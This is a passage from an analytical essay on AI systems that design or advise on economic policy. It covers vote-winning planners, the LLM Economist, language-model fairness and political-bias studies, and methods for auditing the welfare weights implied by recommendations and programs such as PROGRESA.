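| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
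| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule had a weakness. When everyone got an equal share, players could profit from others' contributions without making their own, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but kept the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon contributed more, but the richer player didn't, which kept the fund small.

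Training a planner on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers first recorded people playing the game. They trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted, and then used reinforcement learning to find the division that won the most votes from these virtual players. They tested the resulting division on new groups of people, added the new data, and repeated the process.

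In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the planner's division and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. A choice with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being used, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

| Rival | Votes for the AI planner |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
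| Planner trained on perfectly rational virtual players | 57% |
| Human referees | 63% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had practiced for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to give the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

The planner's division was close to the liberal egalitarian rule, except that players got back almost nothing unless they contributed about half of their coins. This punished free riders, including a rich player who gave 2 coins out of 10. The planner had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could draw its whole policy as a chart of how the payout depends on the contributions. The policy is therefore much easier to explain than the AI Economist's tax schedules.

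The result was weakest in the most unequal games, where the planner won 47% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a share not statistically different from a tie.

### What a vote-winning planner can do to a minority

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained to win votes could favor a majority at the expense of a minority. They consider this less of a problem in their game because the poorer players were the majority, as they usually are in real societies. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as constitutions do.

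Most households in the five-household economy aren't poor. Suppose each household votes for whichever of two policies gives it more income. Policy B beats both doing nothing and Policy C by three votes to two, because households 3, 4 and 5 prefer it. It ties with Policy A, since household 2 has the same income under both. A planner that maximizes votes therefore has a good reason to choose Policy B, even though it leaves the two poorest households worse off than doing nothing would. Household 1 would have 10 thousand more under Policy C than under Policy B, and household 4 would have only 6 thousand less, but their votes count equally.

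In the game, the richer player's ability to stop contributing protected them from the majority. When coins were unequally divided, the planner trained on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the fourth. This failed with real people because the richer player soon stopped contributing, which shrank everyone's payouts and gave even the poorer players less reason to vote for the planner.

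So the richer player was protected because it could withhold something the others needed. A disabled person who can't work, or a small group of refugees, may have nothing to withhold. If a planner cut their support to pay for a tax cut, the total available to everyone else would hardly fall, and the planner could gain votes. For such people, protection has to come from the objective or from limits on what the planner may do.

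Votes also depend on who takes part and what they know. The players had tried both policies for ten rounds, with all the payouts on their screens. Voters rarely have that much experience of two tax systems. The players chose the policy, but the researchers decided who could vote, how unequal the players were, and that a majority would win. The researchers describe the method as a way to design policies for people to consider, and reject letting AI systems make policy without human involvement.

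*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of both the AI Economist and Democratic AI teams, discusses how hard it is to align a policy with a diverse group's wishes. It also recommends that researchers save more powerful neural networks for problems that simpler models can't handle, because they are usually harder to interpret. One planner in the review could pay to reward or punish players in a game where each is tempted to cheat the other. It began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to punishing cheaters as cooperation spread and the rewards became expensive.

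### The LLM Economist

Later planners can search faster and include more people. By 2025, researchers could train an economy like the AI Economist's, with 100 workers, in about 13 minutes. The LLM Economist replaces the specially trained networks with an ordinary language model, but its designers still chose its objective, the sum of each worker's utility divided by income before tax.

According to the abstract, the planner improves social welfare compared with Saez's solution, but the detailed results show the opposite. In the main comparison, with seven tax brackets, both schedules scored higher than the US federal schedule, the planner's by 93% and the Saez-style schedule by 114%. The Saez-style schedule also scored higher than the planner's in a simpler economy with three brackets.

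Karten and colleagues calculated their Saez-style schedules by starting from the planner's solution and searching for improvements nearby. The comparison therefore shows that the planner did not find the best schedule, but not that Saez's formula would have produced a good one without that starting point.

The 93% improvement also doesn't mean workers were almost twice as well off. In the seven-bracket economy, a worker's utility depends partly on whether the language model playing that worker is satisfied with the taxes. One simulated entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 was satisfied because they kept 68 cents of their next dollar, above a target of 65. If a worker is dissatisfied, a penalty lowers their utility. The penalty is set so that the wrong rate in a single bracket cuts utility by half. Much of the improvement over the US schedule may come from avoiding these penalties.

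The penalty lets opinions about taxes affect who pays them. Suppose two workers have the same job and income, but one's biography describes taxes as a punishment for success. A higher tax reduces that worker's utility more, which favors lower rates in brackets with many such people. One defense is that resentment is a real harm. But if a government used people's own statements this way, taxpayers could lower their taxes by claiming to be angrier than they are.

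Unlike the AI Economist's objective, this one can also give a lower score when everyone gets richer, because its weights don't have to add up to 1. Suppose utility is 2 × (√y − 1), where y is income after tax, and ignore the cost of working. With no taxes, a worker who earns 10,000 has a utility of 198 and adds 198 / 10,000, or about 0.020, to the score. A worker who earns 40,000 has a utility of 398 but adds only about 0.010. If every worker's income rose from 10,000 to 40,000, the score would roughly halve.

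The formula also gives an enormous weight to anyone who earns very little before tax, even if they live comfortably on government payments. A worker who earns 100 and receives 10,000 from the government would add about 2 to the score, as much as 100 workers who each earn 10,000 and pay no tax. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as the AI Economist does, would fix the first problem but not this one. Fixed weights, or an Atkinson formula applied to income after tax, would avoid both.

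Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect their planner. At the end of each tax year, candidates published a tax schedule with a written argument for it, and the workers chose the winner by majority vote. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, although nobody had programmed them to form an alliance, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. In a group of 100, the leader changed almost every year. The welfare score jumped when a good schedule won but drifted under a bad one.

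These elections may reveal as much about the language model as about voters, because every worker was a copy of the same small model. That model was trained on a great deal of writing about politics and may just repeat familiar patterns. Karten and colleagues list the reliance on one model, the small population and the workers' fixed skills as limitations. They also drew the workers' ages, jobs and other traits separately, so the simulated population only roughly matches the combinations found among real Americans. A planner could therefore do well by its own score and still misjudge a group such as older self-employed women, because the simulation may get their numbers and incomes wrong.

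## Language models that advise without a stated objective

A minister who asks a chatbot to choose between Policies A, B and C will probably get a recommendation, even without mentioning a welfare measure. The recommendation depends on welfare weights that nobody has stated, and the chatbot may apply different ones the next time it is asked.

A stated objective makes a model's choices much easier to judge. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model with a welfare objective chose higher and more progressive income taxes in a simulated economy. Measured welfare rose by 34%, while GDP fell by 11%. With the pension fund's balance as its objective, the model raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%. Karten and colleagues' planner set lower tax rates than the Saez-style schedule, so people worked more but the government redistributed less. The Saez-style schedule scored higher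 on the stated objective, so by that measure the low rates were a mistake. If an adviser with no stated objective recommended the same rates, they could be a mistake or reflect a low weight on redistribution.

### A mayor and 12 workers

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how 20 language models distribute work. Each model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns research questions and math problems to 12 members, who are smaller language models of very different ability. Only the chosen member earns a commission, whether or not it solves the task. If it fails, the mayor can give the task to another member. The test has 63 sequences of 50 tasks, and each sequence takes about 100 assignments.

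At the start, the mayor sees how each member did on general ability tests. After every assignment, it sees each member's task count and results so far, along with the group's Gini coefficient and return on investment. The researchers chose the tasks so that the same members tend to do well throughout a sequence, which keeps efficiency and equality in conflict. They score the mayor by

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

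The Gini coefficient measures inequality in the number of tasks members receive. The return is the number of tasks solved divided by the computing cost of the answers.

This setup falls between a planner and an adviser. The mayor's instructions are to assign work "fairly and efficiently", but they don't specify how much efficiency to give up for a fairer distribution.

The table compares some of the models with simple rules that Shi and colleagues also tested. The scores aren't exact products of the other two columns, presumably because the researchers averaged them over the sequences.

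| Who or what assigns the tasks | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

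If some of the 12 members shared all the work equally and the rest got none, the equality figure would be the fraction of members who had work. GPT-5-High's distribution was therefore about as unequal as splitting all the work equally among five members, and DeepSeek's about as unequal as splitting it among seven.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models tend to favor efficiency, even when the result is severe inequality. They also find that a model's popularity as a chatbot poorly predicts its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first place in a ranking based on users' votes but came 19th by score.

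### What the score rewards

The researchers multiplied the two figures so that a mayor couldn't score well by pursuing one goal at the other's expense. But the rule that favors the members with the highest returns does that, and it still outscored every model. In a product, doubling the return makes up for halving equality. This rule's equality was about a quarter of what the "fewest tasks" rule achieved, but its return was three times as high, so it lost little overall.

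Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, so a low score doesn't show that a model leans toward efficiency. Grok 4 had the second-highest equality of any model but ranked 16th because its return was the lowest.

The task count is also a doubtful measure of welfare. The commission makes each task a paid job, but the count treats work as a pure benefit, however long it takes. It also leaves out need. If the members were people, a task given to a parent with no other income would count the same as one given to someone with a comfortable pension. Because the mayor can reassign a failed task, failures create extra commissions, so a town whose members often failed would score higher on this measure than one whose members always succeeded.

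The return also doesn't measure how much the town produces. A mayor who solves 20 tasks at a cost of 1 has a higher return than one who solves 40 at a cost of 3. That may suit a company paying for computing time, but a government would usually care about the 20 additional tasks.

### Values or lack of skill

Equality takes almost no skill in this test, because the mayor can see the task counts and could always choose the member with the fewest. A model that distributes the work very unequally is therefore probably prioritizing something else, such as getting tasks done or rewarding ability.

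But the models weren't good at efficiency either. The highest return any model achieved was 69.46, compared with 122.19 for the simple rule. Suppose a mayor used the "fewest tasks" rule for half of the assignments and the "highest returns" rule for the other half. If both rules succeeded equally often, equality would be at least 0.60 and the return would be about 59. DeepSeek scored lower on both, so no preference between equality and return can explain its choices, and at least part of its result must come from a lack of skill.

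One likely mistake is trusting the ability tests too much. Grok 4's task counts correlated at 0.88 with the members' initial test scores but only 0.26 with their actual returns. DeepSeek's correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. The initial table doesn't show what each member costs, so a mayor who relies on it will tend to choose capable but expensive members.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate the two explanations statistically. Their method estimates a model's preferences while allowing for errors such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move. They tested it on three games in which players' own interests conflict with the group's. Preferences estimated from standard choice tests didn't consistently predict how models behaved in the games, but preferences estimated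 from one game helped predict behavior in another. A preference measured in one kind of test may therefore not carry over to policy advice.

### Short answers, threats and rewards

Shi and colleagues also limited how much the mayor could write before each choice, and report that models became more efficient and less equal when they "think less". Their detailed results support only the drop in equality. The columns appear to be mislabeled, but their values match the Gini, the return and the answer length. Read that way, the results show that limiting explanations to one short sentence reduced equality for eight of nine models but raised the return for only five. DeepSeek-V3's equality, for example, fell from 0.59 to 0.42, while its return hardly changed.

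Extended reasoning also seems to make models favor equal treatment in medicine. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) finds that models can judge who is morally responsible about as well as people, but don't act on those judgments when they allocate scarce medical resources. They keep to procedural fairness instead, and do so more strongly with extended reasoning.

In another experiment, the researchers used the instructions to threaten the mayor with dismissal for being unfair, or to promise that greater fairness would strengthen its position. Each message raised equality by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered returns by about 6 or 7. Appeals to justice and shared values raised equality by only 0.02 or 0.03. They infer that models, like people, respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments.

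A simpler possible explanation is that the models were following an order, since the threat and the promise both begin with "You must be fair", while the moral appeals contain no order. A prompt containing only those four words would help test this. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's equality by 0.23, about as much as the gap between the most and least equal models in the basic test, so adding one sentence to a prompt could change the distribution as much as switching models.

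### Dividing money and goods

Other experiments often find that models favor equality. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Most models offered close to half, and their estimated dislike of unequal splits was stronger than is typical in experiments with people. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did.

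But the split depended heavily on the model's role. As an adviser to the player dividing the money, Mistral Small 3.1 suggested giving away about 1%. When similar wording made it the player, it gave away about 44%. Llama 4 Scout showed a similar jump. These models may have favored the person they were advising, which is what many users want. But in government, the same tendency could lead a model to favor the finance ministry's budget over the people who depend on it.

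How a model divides money also depends on the game. Gemma 3 kept everything for itself in the dictator game. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemma model played a version in which the other player can reject the offer. Its choices suggested a stronger aversion to having more than the other player than to having less, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

Dictator games also give the model a stake of its own, unlike most policy advice. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods between other people. One of their examples has two people who value three objects differently:

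| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Total value is highest, at 120, when the first person gets objects 1 and 3. The worst-off person does best when the first person gets only object 1, which gives the two people values of 45 and 65. Perfect equality, at 35 each, requires giving object 3 to the first person and object 1 to the second, and throwing object 2 away.

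In a similar problem, about a third of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. This difference doesn't necessarily count against the models. In all but one of the problems that Hosseini and Khanna took from an earlier human study, the most equal division was wasteful, meaning that someone could have gained without anyone losing.

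The exception included some money to divide, which made it possible to equalize outcomes without waste. People found that solution 55% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o could choose from a short list of divisions, it picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem. It seems to have preferred equality but often failed to work out how to achieve it. A minister who asks a model to design a tax system may therefore get a less equal result than one who asks it to choose between three finished proposals.

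Hosseini and Khanna also told models to care about a particular kind of fairness, which helped only somewhat. After such an instruction, GPT-4o minimized inequality in about 17% of its answers, and the other models almost never did. Changing the order of the goods or the people could also change the answers.

Newer models still differ from people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models and 150 people the same stories about four pirates dividing treasure. Asked whether their own share was acceptable, people said yes 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30%. Asked whether they would rather swap with another pirate, people kept their share 31% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26%.

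The researchers examined the written reasoning of three other models. When asked about an acceptable share, the models usually checked whether they had a quarter of the total value or whether they envied anyone, but when asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain. The wording of a question can thus introduce a fairness standard that the person who wrote it didn't intend. The test covers only judgments about a model's own share, so it doesn't show how the models would divide things among other people.

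### Equality and need

Dividing resources equally is different from giving priority to the worse-off. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) finds that 11 models put justice above other medical values, including patient benefit, but usually took justice to mean equal resources rather than help according to need. If one patient needs ten doses of a drug and another needs two, giving each six wastes four doses and leaves the sicker patient short.

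Models also do badly at recognizing need as officials define it. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models ranked people for homelessness services. Their rankings were almost uncorrelated with official vulnerability scores, and sometimes negatively correlated. Official scores can be wrong, but the models also predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly. A city that switched to a model would change who gets help, even if it hadn't decided to.

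### Questions about economic policy

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play a finance minister, a central bank governor or another senior official, and rate policy proposals from 0 to 100 after reading a forecast of their effects. By varying the forecasts, Chupilkin could estimate how much each outcome changed the rating.

| Change in the forecast | Average change in rating |
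|---|---|
| Unemployment higher rather than lower | −15.9 |
| Pollution up rather than down | −14.5 |
| Gini up 2 points rather than down 2 points | −14.3 |
| Public debt at 90% of GDP rather than below 60% | −9.0 |
| Inflation at 5% rather than about 2% | −7.1 |
| Growth up 2 points rather than up 0.5 points | +2.9 |

A one-point change in the Gini moved the rating almost twice as much as a one-point change in growth. If the same rates held for the much larger changes in the five-household economy, Policy C would score about 34 points above doing nothing, compared with 13 for Policy A and 11 for Policy B. The model would then recommend Policy C, whereas the mayors in the first test mostly accepted severe inequality.

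But the design may exaggerate the difference. Both growth forecasts were good news, while the Gini forecast was good news in one version and bad in the other. A model that reacted mainly to whether the news was good or bad would therefore appear to give growth little weight. Including a forecast in which growth fell would make the test fairer. Four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also gave growth little weight when they rated a fiscal stimulus, but they were given the same forecasts, so their results could have the same problem.

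Questionnaires tend to find a similar lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that models generally support a larger welfare state and oppose free-market economic policy. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that 66 models leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire that included a question on introducing a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

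Barmettler then gave leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums on taxes, health care and other subjects. Most of them now agreed more with centrist parties than with the left. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted. Two models voted against almost everything, whichever side had proposed it, and Grok 4.20 supported only three of the 48 proposals. An adviser like this could reject Policy C even though it has a higher mean, median and lowest income than doing nothing.

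Some models' answers also depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh 98% of the time, while Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time. If a multilingual country used Mistral's model, its language groups could get different advice.

Political bias can also enter a model's advice through its predictions rather than its welfare weights. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models correctly identify the direction of economic effects. On questions about welfare and redistribution, they were 14.7 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer favored government intervention than when it favored the market. On trade questions, the gap was only 1 point. If a model fails to predict that a benefit discourages work, it will recommend the benefit too often, even if its welfare weights are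 exactly what the minister wants.

Models may be more useful for learning what people want in their own lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's did. Such predictions could help designers weigh income against health in a per-person index, but they don't settle how much one person's gain should count against another's loss.

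### What governments have disclosed

Several of the economists who ran Cook and colleagues' dictator-game study work in the Federal Reserve System. The study was research on language models, and it isn't evidence that the Fed takes policy advice from them.

At least two politicians have consulted chatbots without a stated welfare measure. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. In March 2025, *New Scientist* reported on records it had obtained showing that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI.

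In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that a councilman had drafted with ChatGPT without telling his colleagues. The ordinance stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The councilman had already decided what the law should do, so ChatGPT's role was closer to drafting than to choosing a policy.

In a more consequential case, US officials may have used a chatbot to design the new tariffs of April 2025, but this is unproven. The tariff formula divided the US trade deficit in goods with each country by US imports from it, then halved the result. If the United States imported goods worth 100 from a country and exported goods worth 60 to it, the tariff would be 20%. People soon noticed that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked for a simple way to balance trade, but it is simple enough for a person to devise.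 The US trade representative's office did disclose an objective, which was to bring each bilateral trade deficit to zero, although that isn't a measure of anyone's welfare.

None of these cases is evidence that a finance ministry or central bank has let a language model choose between economic policies. They also can't show how often officials ask for such advice privately, because chatbot conversations may leave no public record.

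## How to audit the values in an AI system's recommendations

Even when nobody has stated an AI system's welfare weights, outsiders can learn much about them by querying the system or studying its decisions. If the system has a formula, an auditor can calculate how much each person counts and check the formula for faults. If only decisions are visible, the auditor can work out which weights would explain them. In either case, the auditor should vary the objective and report where the recommendation changes.

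### Testing a formula

An auditor can find the welfare weights in a formula without understanding its code. The auditor enters a list of incomes, notes the score, raises one person's income slightly and notes the score again. The change in the score divided by the change in income is that person's weight.

Suppose a planner's designers define its score as mean income multiplied by (1 − k × Gini), and set k to 1.5 because they care a great deal about inequality. In the five-household economy, the do-nothing incomes score 16. An extra thousand for household 1 raises the score by 0.44, but an extra thousand for household 5 lowers it by 0.04. The planner could raise its score by destroying some of household 5's income, even if nobody else received it. In a large population this can happen with any k above 1. Designers who only wanted to favor the poor might not notice that they had given some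 incomes a negative weight until they calculated it.

Three properties are worth testing in any formula:

- A gain to one person that costs nobody else anything should not lower the score.
- A transfer from a richer to a poorer person that keeps their ranks should not lower the score (the Pigou–Dalton principle).
- Swapping two people's incomes should not change the score, because it shouldn't matter who is who.

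The formula with k = 1.5 fails only the gains test, and the median fails only the transfers test. The LLM Economist's objective fails the swap test, because the same tax lowers a worker's utility more if the worker's biography expresses resentment of taxes.

A measure can have a good reason to fail the swap test. A wheelchair user may need 30 thousand a year to live as well as someone else does on 20 thousand. But designers can build that difference into the per-person index, where critics can see it and dispute its size. Swapping two people's adjusted incomes would then leave the score unchanged.

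Passing a test on one list of incomes is weak evidence, because some faults appear only in extreme cases. When its weights were allowed to change as workers earned, the AI Economist's "utilitarian" objective failed the test of gains only when one of two workers had about eleven times as many coins as the other. An auditor should try thousands of random lists, including some with zeros, ties or one enormous income. A single failure shows that the formula has a fault.

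The formula also has to suit its inputs. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out which formulas satisfy a group of basic axioms, depending on what we can compare between people. Only the sum qualifies if we can compare the size of people's gains but not their levels of well-being, and only the lowest or the highest level qualifies if we can compare levels but not gains. Atkinson-type formulas need a scale with a true zero, on which it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another.

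Life satisfaction may not have a true zero. Suppose two people would have scores of 1 and 8 under one policy and 3 and 3 under another. The Nash product, which multiplies the scores, is higher under the equal policy (9 versus 8). If the survey had numbered the same answers from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the scores would be 2 and 9 under the first policy and 4 and 4 under the second, and the product would be higher under the unequal policy (18 versus 16). The sum is higher under the unequal policy on both scales. An auditor can check for this problem by adding the same constant to everyone's score and seeing whether the ranking changes.

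### Inferring inequality aversion from choices

Each choice an adviser makes limits the weights it could be using, even if it has no explicit formula. For instance, if an adviser prefers Policy A to doing nothing in the five-household economy, and its choices fit the Atkinson formula, its ε is below about 1.27.

| The adviser prefers | What this implies under the Atkinson formula |
|---|---|
| Policy A to doing nothing | ε is below about 1.27 |
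| Policy B to doing nothing | ε is below about 1.21 |
| Policy A to Policy C | ε is below about 0.66 |
| Policy B to Policy C | ε is below about 0.36 |
| Policy C to doing nothing | Nothing, because C scores higher at every ε |
| Policy B to Policy A | The adviser isn't following the formula, because A scores higher at every ε |

An adviser that prefers C to A, and A to doing nothing, has an ε between 0.66 and 1.27. The auditor can narrow this range by asking about small transfers. A transfer from household 5 to household 1 is worthwhile if the share that arrives is larger than (10/100)^ε. If the adviser approves the transfer when a little over 10% arrives but rejects it when 5% arrives, its ε is between about 1 and 1.3.

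Some sets of choices fit no welfare measure. If an adviser prefers A to C, C to B and B to A, no score can match those preferences. Such cycles can come from plausible principles as well as from carelessness. The 2021 version of Sher's *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* includes an example of this, with weights that rise with the tax a person pays.

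### Learning from inconsistent choices

A language model may prefer Policy A in one conversation and Policy C in the next. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, allow for this by assuming that mistakes are more likely when two options are close in value. In one version of their model, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (log M₁ − log M₂)))

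Here τ measures how consistent the decision-maker is, and M is the welfare from each option, given by

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p)

There are d people, each with a utility u and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal and incomes replace utilities, this is the Atkinson formula with ε = 1 − p. An adviser with ε = 1 and τ = 10 would prefer Policy C to doing nothing 81% of the time, and Policy A to doing nothing 60% of the time.

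Pardeshi and colleagues prove how the number of observed choices needed for a given accuracy grows with the population, d. If the auditor knows the weights and needs to find only p, it grows in proportion to log d. If the auditor has to find the weights too, it grows in proportion to d × log d. Increasing the population from a thousand to a million would double the number of choices needed in the first case and multiply it by 2,000 in the second. An auditor of national policy would therefore do better to estimate weights for ten income groups than for each citizen.

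Random errors further increase the number of choices needed. If a fraction ρ of the choices are wrong, that number is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 2ρ)². The multiplier is about 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are wrong, and when half are wrong the choices contain no information.

These guarantees assume that the auditor knows everyone's utility under every option, that the cases come independently from the same source, and that the decision-maker follows a formula of this family. The researchers also tested their algorithm only on simulated decisions, not on those of a real official. They used utility functions that an earlier study had estimated for 18 people involved in distributing donated food, and chose p and the weights themselves. The algorithm came closer to the right weights as they added data and reduced the noise. It had more trouble finding p when p was negative, probably because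 changing p then has less effect on how well the formula fits. Negative values of p correspond to values of ε above 1, so strong inequality aversion may be harder to measure than weak inequality aversion.

### An audit of Mexico's PROGRESA program

Outside such simulations, auditors have to estimate what each person gains, and the estimate can reverse their conclusion. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) audited PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and gave poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. The program ranked households within poor villages by a poverty score based on characteristics such as housing materials, occupation and household structure.

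Indigenous households ranked well above others that were similar in income, size, age and education. This could mean that the program favored them or that they gained more from the money. If one household gains twice as much as another and a program gives them equal priority, it implicitly gives the household with the larger gain half the weight of the other.

Björkegren and colleagues write the value of including a household as

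value = w × (b₁ × change in log consumption + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days + a)

The welfare weight w depends on the household's income and size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. The three b's measure how much each outcome counts. The constant a is the value of giving a household the money regardless of its measured effects, and the researchers set it to 1 so that the b's are relative to it.

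They began by estimating who benefits. The government had chosen 320 of 506 villages at random to join the program in 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. Using data on 6,784 households in both groups, the researchers estimated how the program's effects varied with household characteristics, then predicted them for each household. On average, the program raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days by 0.165 per young child, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

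They then looked for the weights that best explained the program's ranking of 7,767 households, all with both a young child and a school-age child. Their model fills the places from the top down. The chance that a household takes the next place is

exp(its value) / sum of exp(value) over all households not yet placed

Suppose three households have values of 2, 1 and 0. The household with a value of 2 has a 67% chance of ranking first, and the household with a value of 1 then has a 73% chance of ranking above the last one. The chance of the whole ranking is the product, 49%. A computer tries different weights until it finds the ones that make the program's actual ranking most likely.

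This calculation needs some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much weight it gets. Otherwise the welfare weights alone could explain any ranking. The researchers used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, assuming that officials had no reason to care about them directly. The assumption would fail if such details indicated a kind of need that officials cared about but the survey didn't measure.

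| Characteristic | Effect on priority in the ranking | Effect on implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (per log unit) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional member | +0.116 | +0.104 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

Indigenous households had higher priority, but their implied weight was about 16% lower than that of otherwise similar households (the paper reports 17.4%, which is in log units). This is possible because priority also depends on how much a household gains. Suppose the program raises log consumption by 0.25 in an indigenous household and by 0.10 in another. With the estimated b₁ of 6.07, and ignoring health and schooling, the benefits are worth 2.52 and 1.61. Reducing the indigenous household's figure by 16% gives 2.12, so it still ranks higher.

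The 95% confidence interval for the indigenous weight, −0.225 to −0.042, excludes zero, but the negative sign depends on the model. The weight turns positive if consumption enters the formula directly instead of as a logarithm, or if the researchers use only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both versions it remains smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking suggests. It is therefore safer to conclude that the ranking greatly overstates how much the program favored indigenous households than that the program was biased against them.

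The other weights favor households that are poorer, larger and less educated. Doubling a household's income lowers its weight by about 12%. This adds to the effect of the logarithm, which already favors households that consume less. A household whose head finished middle school has about half the weight of one whose head did not.

About 55% of the program's average implied value comes from providing the money at all, about 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling, even though the program's documents emphasized children's health and education. Families decide how to spend the money, and in this model the b's for health and schooling measure only how far the program's valuation differs from the family's own. A figure near zero could therefore mean that officials were content to leave these choices to parents.

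The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. The typical respondent gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others (+0.065) and educated households only slightly less (−0.065). A revised poverty score from 2003 implies a similar weight for indigenous households (+0.062), but it favors low-income households less than the 1999 score did. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), an article about the research, suggests that civil society groups could run such audits without officials' permission, for example on a proposed vaccine allocation before a public hearing.

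An AI adviser is in some ways easier to audit than a government program. An auditor can invent households, state how much each would gain, and ask the adviser to rank them, without needing a randomized trial. The adviser can also produce thousands of rankings with little compute, which makes the estimates more precise.

### Weights implied by a tax schedule

Economists can also find the weights behind a tax schedule by using the theory of optimal taxation in reverse. They assume the existing schedule is the best one by some welfare measure and calculate what that measure must be. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) cites Christiansen's 1977 work as an early example of this "inverse-optimum" approach.

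Solving Saez's formula for G, the average weight on people above some income, gives

G = 1 − a × e × rate / (1 − rate)

With a top rate of 50% and the earlier values of 1.5 for a and 0.25 for the elasticity e, G is 0.63, so the tax schedule implies that an extra dollar for top earners counts 63% as much as a dollar for the average person. If e is 0.5, G falls to 0.25, and if e is 0.8, it falls to −0.2. The same rate can therefore imply moderate concern for top earners or a wish to make them poorer, depending on how strongly people respond to taxes.

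Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, found this ambiguity in France. They studied single workers in a 1995 household survey, whose marginal tax rates ran from about 18% at the bottom to 36% at the top. Including health insurance contributions raised these rates by roughly 15 points. With an elasticity of 0.1, the weights were all positive and fell as income rose. With an elasticity of 0.5 and health contributions included, the weights on the richest 5% were negative.

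The weights stay positive up to an elasticity of about 0.35 with health contributions included, and about 0.75 without them. French estimates at the time ranged from 0.1 or 0.2 for men to about 0.5 for married women, so the evidence didn't settle whether the weights were positive. Bourguignon and Spadaro conclude that French officials either believed people responded weakly to taxes or gave the richest taxpayers negative weight. Both explanations assume that officials were maximizing something, but the rates may have come from decades of political compromise.

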